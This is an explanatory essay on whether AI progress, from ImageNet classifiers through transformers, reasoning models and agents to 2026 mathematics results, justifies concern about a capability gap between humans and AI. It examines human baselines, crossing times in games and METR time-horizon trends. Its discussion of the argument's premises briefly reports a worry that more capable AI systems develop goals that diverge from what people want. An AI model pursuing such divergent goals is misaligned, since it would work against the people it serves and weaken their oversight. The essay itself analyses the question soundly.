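# Does the pace of AI progress from image classifiers to language models justify concern about a gap between humans and AI?

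## The argument from two decades of progress

For much of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), programmers wrote the rules of AI systems by hand. Since about 2012, the leading systems have learned from examples instead, and they have gone from naming the object in a photograph to writing large programs and proving new theorems. Many people who watched this progress extrapolate from it. They expect AI to far surpass human ability, and they worry about the result.

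### From ImageNet to agents

In 2006 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on a very large collection of labelled photographs. An earlier collection, Caltech 101, held 9,146 images in 101 categories. ImageNet, which Li's team presented in 2009, grew to more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries sorted them. From 2010, programs competed in a yearly contest to sort pictures into 1,000 of these categories. The contest was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark reaches saturation when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the systems. The organisers ended the contest in 2017 because the programs had, in effect, solved it.

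The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a program called AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. AlexNet was a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. The first layer receives the image's pixels, and the last produces a label.

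The weights begin as random values, and training adjusts them automatically. A separate program feeds in a picture whose label is known, measures how far the network's output is from that label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes over about a million pictures, the network can label pictures it was not trained on. AlexNet had 60 million weights (also called parameters), and its makers could train that many only by using graphics processors. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories had already built networks of the same family between 1988 and 1998, and cash machines used them to read cheques. AlexNet was far larger and was trained on far more data.

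Progress in language required a new design. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network for sequences such as sentences. Earlier networks for text mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words together and computes, for each word, how much weight to give the others. This lets many processors share the training, and the transformer beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation after much less training.

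A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. After "The train to Leeds leaves at", a good model gives "noon" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next, so nobody has to label the text. OpenAI trained increasingly large models this way in its GPT series. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported that the model could take on a new language task from a few typed examples, with no further training, though it still did badly on some test sets. Unlike AlexNet, which could only classify images, GPT-3 could do many different tasks. OpenAI later turned a model in the series into the chatbot ChatGPT by training it further on conversations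 and on human ratings of its replies.

The next change was in how models learn. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from its own attempts instead of copying worked answers. A scoring rule rewards each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, meaning a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. o1's scores rose with more training and with more computing time per question. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version that reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read, and a second that started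 from a few thousand examples of conversational, human-style reasoning to fix this.

By 2026 agents had taken over much of the work. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run it, read the error messages and try again without a person at each step. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, recounts returning from leave that February to find that some colleagues had stopped writing code and spent their time directing and checking agents. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists some of what AI systems had done by then. One constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Others translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to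 another in under two weeks, and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system.

### Which twenty years

People often say that all this took "twenty years". Only one plausible starting point is exactly that far back.

| Starting point | Year | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, the last of LeCun's cheque-reading networks | 1998 | 28 |
| Caltech 101 | 2003 | 23 |
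| Li begins work on ImageNet | 2006 | 20 |
| Li's team presents ImageNet | 2009 | 17 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 14 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 9 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 6 |
| o1 | 2024 | 2 |

The choice of starting year affects how fast progress appears. An average that starts in 2012 begins with a breakthrough and leaves out the slower years before it. Starting in 1998 includes those years, which lowers the average and makes recent progress look like an acceleration. No single measurement covers the whole period. Scores for labelling photographs and for olympiad mathematics share no unit, and the record of language models as general-purpose systems is only about six years long. All the entries in the table do share a method, neural networks that improve with more data and computing.

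### What a capability gap is

A capability gap exists when AI systems do most intellectual work much better, faster or more cheaply than the best humans. Its three components are quality, speed and breadth. Cost belongs with speed because both determine how much work of a given standard a person can get done in a week.

An AI system can surpass humans in speed, quality or breadth without surpassing them in all three. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes a mind that does what humans do, only faster, from one that can do intellectual work humans cannot manage in practice but need not be any faster. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, led on quality but had no breadth. Clark had an agent read a few hundred research papers and draw twenty charts from them. Such charts take Clark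 weeks by hand and took the agent minutes, so its lead was mostly in speed. OpenAI's o1 outscored experts with doctorates on a set of hard science questions, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in all respects. On some natural-language tasks, human judges did not prefer its preview version to the older GPT-4o.

A gap between humans and AI can open even if the quality of AI's work doesn't improve, because the work can get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years.

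The same report sets a much higher bar for what it calls artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. A capability gap requires much less, and could exist for years before any system met the DeepMind definition.

### The argument and its four premises

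Clark (2025) makes this argument in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He traces progress from the 2012 ImageNet result through AlphaGo, GPT-1 and GPT-2, and describes a decade of watching new abilities appear as developers added computing power. He concludes, "I do not see technical blockers in front of us." Clark expects AI systems to advance very far, and is "deeply afraid" because as they grow more capable they develop more complicated goals, which do not always match what people want.

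The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI smarter than humans, makes this argument in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* Twenty years ago, according to MIRI, researchers thought superintelligence was far off because AI could not recognise images, translate, write programs or play Go. AI can now do all of these. MIRI would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

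Taken apart, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Progress in AI has been fast.
2. The rate will roughly continue.
3. Human level is not a stopping point.
4. A large gap between AI and humans would be a reason for concern.

The first three claims, if true, make a gap likely but not necessarily dangerous. People who treat likelihood and danger as one question tend to misunderstand each other, since a person can expect a gap within a few years and welcome it, or think it would be a catastrophe and doubt that it is near.

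The claim that AI has progressed fast is about the past, so we can test it against completed cases and trend measurements, though the result depends partly on the measure chosen. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) charts AI test scores against human scores in several fields. Handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach the human level, while later fields took only a few years. But according to a note to the chart, this difference shouldn't be given too much weight, because it depends partly on when researchers began comparing machines with people. If they had started testing language understanding earlier, its rise would look slower.

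The argument depends mostly on continuation, which comes in two versions, the first about the rate of progress. In the 2026 lecture, Clark asks why progress wouldn't continue ("And why wouldn't it?") and answers that performance has grown fairly predictably with computing power and data, and that companies have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to more. Testing this version requires knowing what caused the past gains, whether those causes can keep growing, how comparable trends in other technologies ended, and how earlier forecasts of AI turned out. A steady rise in computing power would not be enough to show that the rate will hold. Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth in computing power produces only steady progress if each equal step in ability needs a multiple of the computing power of the step before, but exponential progress if ability grows in proportion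 to computing power. They think either is possible, or anything between.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue, without extrapolating a curve, that researchers keep overcoming obstacles and will probably overcome the next ones. On the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* cites AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3 as examples of barriers that researchers overcame. A companion page, *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, adds the old complaint that language models could not carry out long chains of reasoning, a limitation that reasoning models have since addressed. This is a decent induction, but a list of past obstacles omits those that remain and gives little information about how long each took to overcome. MIRI concedes that solutions can arrive surprisingly late, as with the rare failures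 of self-driving cars, and that nothing known rules out a stall in language models. So this version of the argument supports the view that a gap may well come, but gives much weaker support to any date.

In her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped with open problems in biology. But she rejects extrapolating from this progress because she denies that benchmark scores track general ability. Skill at one task often predicts skill at similar ones in people, but often not in AI systems. GPT-4 did very well on programming questions published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had seen the earlier questions in training. Researchers at Apple found that adding an irrelevant detail to simple arithmetic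 problems made every model they tested do substantially worse. If models can score well on a benchmark without the ability it is meant to measure, the trend in past scores predicts future scores but perhaps not much else. Mitchell's examples concern older models, and contaminated test questions cannot explain a proof that nobody had found before. Still, her objection holds against anyone who infers general ability from benchmark scores.

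MIRI, though alarmed about AI, also warns against forecasting when AI will reach human level by plotting the growth of computing power up to a supposed human-level mark. Our World in Data describes a well-known study of this kind by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose updated estimate gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. MIRI objects that the trendline is a measurement while the mark is almost pure speculation, and that drawing them on one chart makes them look equally solid. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, a 2024 forum post that itself argues from trends to superintelligence, puts the brain's computing rate somewhere between 10^12 and 10^28 operations per second. A quantity that doubles every six months needs about 27 years to cross that range.

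A trend can be real and still level off, so **whether AI will stop at human level** is a separate question. The forum post argues that human brains prove general intelligence is physically possible, which is true but shows only that machines could reach human level. Genewein and colleagues argue that machines could go further because digital systems can do things brains cannot: run faster on faster hardware, hold far more in working memory, copy themselves and their experience exactly, and pool what many copies have learned. They think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems, and expect any ceiling to come from diminishing returns or limits on computing. They also describe a doubt raised by Neil Lawrence, that humans may be forced to form deep abstractions because they communicate through a very narrow channel, and that machines without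 this constraint might never learn to do so.

Uneven abilities also make "human level" hard to pinpoint. By the time a system matches the median person on its weakest tasks, it will already be far better than everyone on its strongest, so there may never be a year in which AI and humans are equal. Evidence on this premise comes from fields where machines have already passed the best people, from AI's performance in real work, and from models of how AI could speed up its own development.

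**Concern** is the premise that no capability measurement can establish, because it depends on what the systems would aim at, who would control them, and how quickly people hand work over to them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system. Clark's fear is about the systems' goals, which could go wrong early in that chain, before most of the institutions Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind can respond.

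## How fast machines have passed the human range in images, games and mathematics

The human range on a task is the span between an untrained person's performance and the best expert's. For a few tasks, researchers can date when machines reached the bottom of this range and when they passed the top. Machines took about three years to cross it in labelling photographs and about 49 years in chess. The difference is partly real and partly a result of how people chose the two ends of the range.

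### ImageNet and its human baseline

The ImageNet contest ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of photographs whose one official label was not among a program's five guesses. The extra guesses help when a photograph shows several objects. One labelled "desk" may also show a screen and a coffee mug, and a program has no way to determine which object the label refers to.

In the ImageNet competitions of 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25% of the pictures wrong. In 2012 AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. The winning error rate then fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

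People usually compare these numbers with a human error of about 5%, which comes from one man's score. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) describes how two people took the test. The first was Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, as Karlsson recounts in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*. Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, using a list of all 1,000 categories with 13 example photographs of each. He got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The second person practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and got 12% wrong. The winning program of 2013 had an error of 11.7%, so by the second person's score it had already passed a trained human.

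In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below Karpathy's. The lead was 0.16 of a percentage point. Karpathy's score rests on 1,500 images, so sampling error alone makes it uncertain by about one point in either direction, and the two results were effectively tied. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015), the team's paper, says that a better score on this dataset does not mean that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general.

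In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely course of AI, tried to estimate how long machines took to cross that range. For the lower end, five untrained people took the test with Karpathy's interface and no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. For the upper end, the group used Karpathy's score as the trained level. On these definitions, the group estimates that machines took over 14 years to reach the untrained level, from LeNet in 1998 to AlexNet in 2012, and three more years to reach the trained level in 2015.

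The three-year estimate is sensitive to where the human range starts. If AI Impacts had started the range at the best of its five volunteers instead of the median, no contest winner would have entered it before 2014, and crossing it would have taken about a year.

AlexNet looks like a sudden leap on a chart of yearly winners. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the leap in years of earlier progress. It equals three years if progress is measured in percentage points of error, four on a logarithmic scale, and six if measured by the reciprocal of the error. AI Impacts prefers the last two scales, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. All three figures fall short of the ten-year jump that the group was looking for. But the contest had run only twice before AlexNet entered, and almost any type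 of curve can be fitted to two points, so the finding is weak evidence either way on whether AlexNet's 2012 result broke from the earlier trend.

### Whether the machines were ahead

In 2019 and 2020, several groups of researchers re-examined what ImageNet scores meant. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original recipe closely. Every program did worse on the new photographs, and even the best lost about 11 percentage points when allowed one guess per picture. However, the newest programs lost the least, and the ranking of programs hardly changed. If researchers had merely tuned their programs to the old test, the newest ones should have lost the most. Karlsson therefore goes too far in concluding that the programs are good at recognising ImageNet's own images and little else. The progress was real, though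 the original scores overstated how accurate the programs had become.

The labels were a second problem. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had a set of programs propose labels for each picture. For about half of the 50,000 images, at least one program disagreed with the official label, and five people then judged whether each proposed label applied. The gains of recent programs were substantially smaller when measured against these judgements than against the original labels.

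The most thorough comparison with people is *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which took a year. Three of the researchers first recorded every label that could count as correct for 40,000 images, with a 400-page guide and help from a dog-show judge. Then five of them trained on the categories and labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from Recht's new set. They made one guess per image, which counted as right if it matched any correct label.

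| | ImageNet images, % right | New images, % right |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| Best program tested (FixRes) | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Most accurate person on ImageNet | 97.3 | 96.5 |

The five people beat the programs of early 2015 by three to nine percentage points, so the first claims of superhuman accuracy were premature. Only the newest programs of 2020 matched the best person on the original images, and none did on the new ones. If 2020 is the right date, machines took eight years to cross the human range rather than three. On pictures of objects, excluding animals, the best person was over 99% accurate on both sets, while the best program was 95% accurate on the original set and 89% on the new one.

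All five people had helped write the study, which is a fair reason to be suspicious, and three of them had seen the test images months before. But the most accurate was one of the two who hadn't seen them.

Much of this human lead has since disappeared. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programs can recognise pictures unlike any they were trained on. It introduced six distortions too strange to be common on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph out of tiny unrelated photographs, and tested 19 people on the distorted images in a darkened laboratory. The best programs matched or beat the best person. The people had only 2.5 seconds per image and 16 categories to choose from, so the test measured quick recognition, but people used to win tests of this kind.

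Other gaps remain, mostly where recognition requires putting a scene together. In *GestaltBench* (2026), three models that read both images and text found between 18% and 30% of the figures hidden in 60 pictures, while two people found 67%. In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026), the best of 27 models trailed the average person by 33 points on questions about how objects move and what people in a video intend. The models in that comparison, such as GPT-5, date from 2025. But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the strongest models were better than young adults at spotting the fake portraits, although the confidence they reported was a poor guide to whether they were right.

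### Scores that run out

No machine could have scored far above people on ImageNet. If a person's error rate is 5%, a machine can beat them by at most five percentage points, whether it sees slightly better than any human or a hundred times better.

The real ceiling is lower than 100% because many labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that about 12% of the official labels were incorrect and that a third of the images showed objects from several categories. Programs can still match a wrong label if their training images contain the same mistake, and then a higher score means better imitation of the mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the 1,892 images that all of 66 programs got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 204 images,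 or 0.4% of the validation set, showed a single, correctly labelled object.

Image classifiers still make some obvious mistakes when scored on corrected labels. Vasudevan and colleagues, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the remaining apparent mistakes of programs that scored about 97% on such labels. Nearly half of these were not mistakes, but 40% were clearly wrong to a human.

Chess has a scale with no top. Players gain or lose rating points (called Elo points) according to whom they beat, and the difference *d* between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half:

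expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. The best engine was rated 3558 in July 2020, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). With that 676-point lead, the engine would be expected to score about 98%. The comparison is rough because people and engines earn their ratings in separate pools, but the gap is clearly large.

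Even in chess, the percentage of games won against people would have stopped showing much progress once engines won nearly all of them. A grandmaster would barely notice the difference between an engine that wins 98% of games and one that wins 99.9%. Engine ratings keep rising because engines also play each other. In Go, DeepMind's October 2017 version of AlphaGo won 89 games to 11 against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. By the chess rating formula, that is a gain of about 360 points in five months, all of it above the human range.

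Draughts lies between these cases. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A machine can get better at beating weak opponents, but it can never do better than draw against a perfect player. The task therefore partly determines how large a gap can grow and whether anyone can see it. Ratings can show gaps that are hard to see in percentage scores, and a benchmark on which humans and machines both score in the high nineties is almost useless for judging which is better.

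### Crossing times in four games

AI Impacts applied its method to draughts, chess, Go and the video game StarCraft, in which players command armies in real time.

| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 21 |
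| ImageNet, AI Impacts' dates | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Several of these dates are uncertain. The chess figure for 1957 comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts could not find. For the end date, the group used the year an engine's rating overtook the highest human rating. It did not use 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because winning one match does not make a program the stronger player overall. If it had, the time to cross the human range would be 40 years.

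AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the end of the crossing to a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, and Chinook never beat him in a match.

The StarCraft date is based on DeepMind's AlphaStar, which in December 2018 won 5–0 against a professional who was one of the strongest players in the world but not the best. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, adds that how AI compares with human players depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands. A program limited to human speed compares less well.

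Chess has the longest continuous record, and its engines improved nearly as fast after passing the best human as before. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the best engine of 1984 at 1631 points. From then until 2006, when Rybka passed the human record with 2902 points, the top rating rose by about 58 points a year. Over the next 14 years it rose by about 47 a year.

Progress in Go was less even. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion, but they spent most of that time at amateur level. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start (Slate Star Codex, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, 2017). Less than two decades later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Someone who followed only professional Go would have seen machines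 rise from no threat to champion in well under two years.

### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics is the newest case, and by far the fastest. A convenient starting point is o1's September 2024 result on the olympiad qualifying exam, a test for very able school pupils. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has much harder problems with known answers. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on it rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, far ahead of what most forecasters expected.

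With scores at 94%, FrontierMath, like ImageNet, has little room left to measure further progress. Unsolved problems are a better measure because they have no answer key and no maximum score, and solving one by definition goes beyond what people had managed. AI systems solved a great many of them in 2026.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about the limits of computation. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the answers from standard methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*,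 Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Prime numbers become rarer as one counts higher, and a known formula estimates how many lie below any given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a very tight limit on how far the true count can differ from that estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The proof ran to 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.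 Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers within a day.

AI systems went from the olympiad exam to the Riemann hypothesis in twenty-six months. They did not go from the level of a gifted teenager to beyond every living expert so quickly in any game or image test. But mathematics has no equivalent of a chess rating, so the two achievements can't be measured on one scale. The count of solved problems also omits the systems' failures, which few people announce.

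People also contributed to the biggest result. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas could work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The achievement therefore belongs to a first-rate mathematician working with an AI system. It is hard to tell how far either would have got alone, although mathematicians without AI had failed for 167 years.

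Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof grew past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Machines are now better than people at finding proofs that a computer can check, but on this evidence they are still bad at writing proofs that a mathematician can learn from.

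### The claim that the human range is narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people overestimate how far apart human minds are. We tend to imagine a scale with a mouse at the bottom, then a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and Albert Einstein, at roughly equal distances. Yudkowsky thinks the last two belong very close together, because human brains have nearly the same structure and size, and nearly all the evolution that produced human intelligence happened before the first human was born. Nick Bostrom makes the same case in *Superintelligence*. Slate Star Codex describes what this could mean for AI. Machines might reach the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, then match an ordinary person on the first day of 2040 and Einstein on the second.

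If that is right, AI would go from doing an ordinary person's job to outperforming everyone in almost no time. This matters a great deal for the argument from past progress, because a large gap between humans and AI would then open with very little warning.

Machines took 38 years to get from beginner to champion level at draughts, 49 at chess and over 30 at Go. In each game, they took less time to reach beginner level, getting there soon after they could play at all, or at least within two decades. Yudkowsky's picture implies the opposite pattern, a long approach to the human range followed by a short crossing. Of the completed cases, only ImageNet fits that pattern, and its crossing is short only if one man's score is accepted as the top of the range.

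Slate Star Codex, whose author had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, discusses several ways to reconcile it with the data. One, from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, is that people differ in ability partly because everyone carries some harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine will usually make it worse, but we learn little from this about how hard the machine was to design or how to improve it. Similarly, two brains can differ by only a few faults and perform very differently, but engineers may not be able to close that small gap quickly. This seems right, though it doesn't explain why the distance from a mouse to an ordinary person is not much greater.

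Another possibility is that the human range in chess is wide because brains did not evolve to play it. Brains evolved for seeing and moving, and most people use only a small part of that power in chess, so beginners play almost as badly as possible. On this account, the range should be narrow for tasks that brains evolved to do. Slate Star Codex's counterexample is driving, where in 2017 machines had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. ImageNet fits the account better than it seems to, because the difference between Karpathy and an untrained person was largely knowledge of 1,000 category names, which a program learns in training. Of Karpathy's errors, 37% came from fine distinctions such as dog breeds, and another 24% from not realising that a category was on the list.

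A third explanation is that machine abilities can be uneven even within one task, which can keep a program's average inside the human range for a long time. The ImageNet errors support this, since about a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes were on small or thin objects and Karpathy made none of that kind. The Riemann proof also supports it, because the machine surpassed any human at discovery but explained its part less well than a competent student would.

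Yudkowsky's claim about brains could still be true despite these results. A beginner and a grandmaster differ mainly in years of practice, and the crossing times in the table measure that distance. If the range instead started at the level an average person could reach with full training, it would be much narrower, and machines might well have crossed it in a few years. But employers and everyone else compare AI with people who have the training they have now, and on that comparison the range has usually been wide.

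The years in the table also depend on how fast the machines' resources grew. Older chess engines searched through possible moves, and the number of possibilities multiplies with every extra move ahead. Computer speed doubled every couple of years, but this let the engines search only slightly further ahead each time. With a different method, or faster growth in computing power, machines would cross the same range in less time. That is one plausible reason mathematics took so much less time than chess, and it makes the older crossing times a poor guide to the next one.

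This section covers only tasks on which machines have passed the whole human range. It leaves out every task on which they entered that range and are still within it, as was the case for driving in 2017, so it makes passing the range look faster and more certain than it is. The examples do give good evidence that machines kept improving after passing the best human in chess and Go, the two cases where further improvement was possible and there is a record of what happened next.

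## Trend measurements of language models

Saturation hides the differences between models at the top of a benchmark. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that differences are also hidden at the bottom, where a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. Language models now move from the bottom of a benchmark to the top so quickly that no single test covers more than a small part of their progress. For example, GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was extremely difficult for AI in early 2024 and was nearly saturated about a year later.

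Two research groups have found ways to track progress for longer. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one scale. METR's chart is better known. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it helped start calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

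### Timing people and testing machines

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.

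Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average did the tasks first. On most of the longer tasks, they earned bonuses for finishing and for being fast. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The shortest tasks, such as choosing the shell script from a list of four files, took a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster took eight hours. The researchers set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable time.

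AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log2 *h* − log2 *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *b* that best match the model's passes and failures.

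Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and *b* is 0.6. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer than 2 hours, so the part in the inner brackets is −2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. The 80% horizon comes from solving the formula for *t*. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so *b*(log2 *h* − log2 *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than 2 hours, which is about 24 minutes. For 99% success, the task would have to take a person about 36 seconds.

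OpenAI's GPT-5 was very close to this example. In August 2025, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% figure does not mean it had an even chance at every two-hour task. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

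### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to early 2025. GPT-3 failed every task that took a person more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Over that period, the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. The 80% horizon doubled at almost exactly the same rate, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was only about 15 minutes.

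In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the measurements with 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, partly because METR kept its old results for models released before 2023. For models released since then, it fell to 4.3 months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the latest update. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

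| Tasks | Models | Doubling time (interval) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days (171–249) | 3.3 times |
| Same tasks, more recent models added | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| November 2026, longer tasks added | frontier models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

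The drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is probably only partly due to acceleration. On the original tasks, adding the later models of 2025 shortened the doubling time since 2019 from 212 days to 196.

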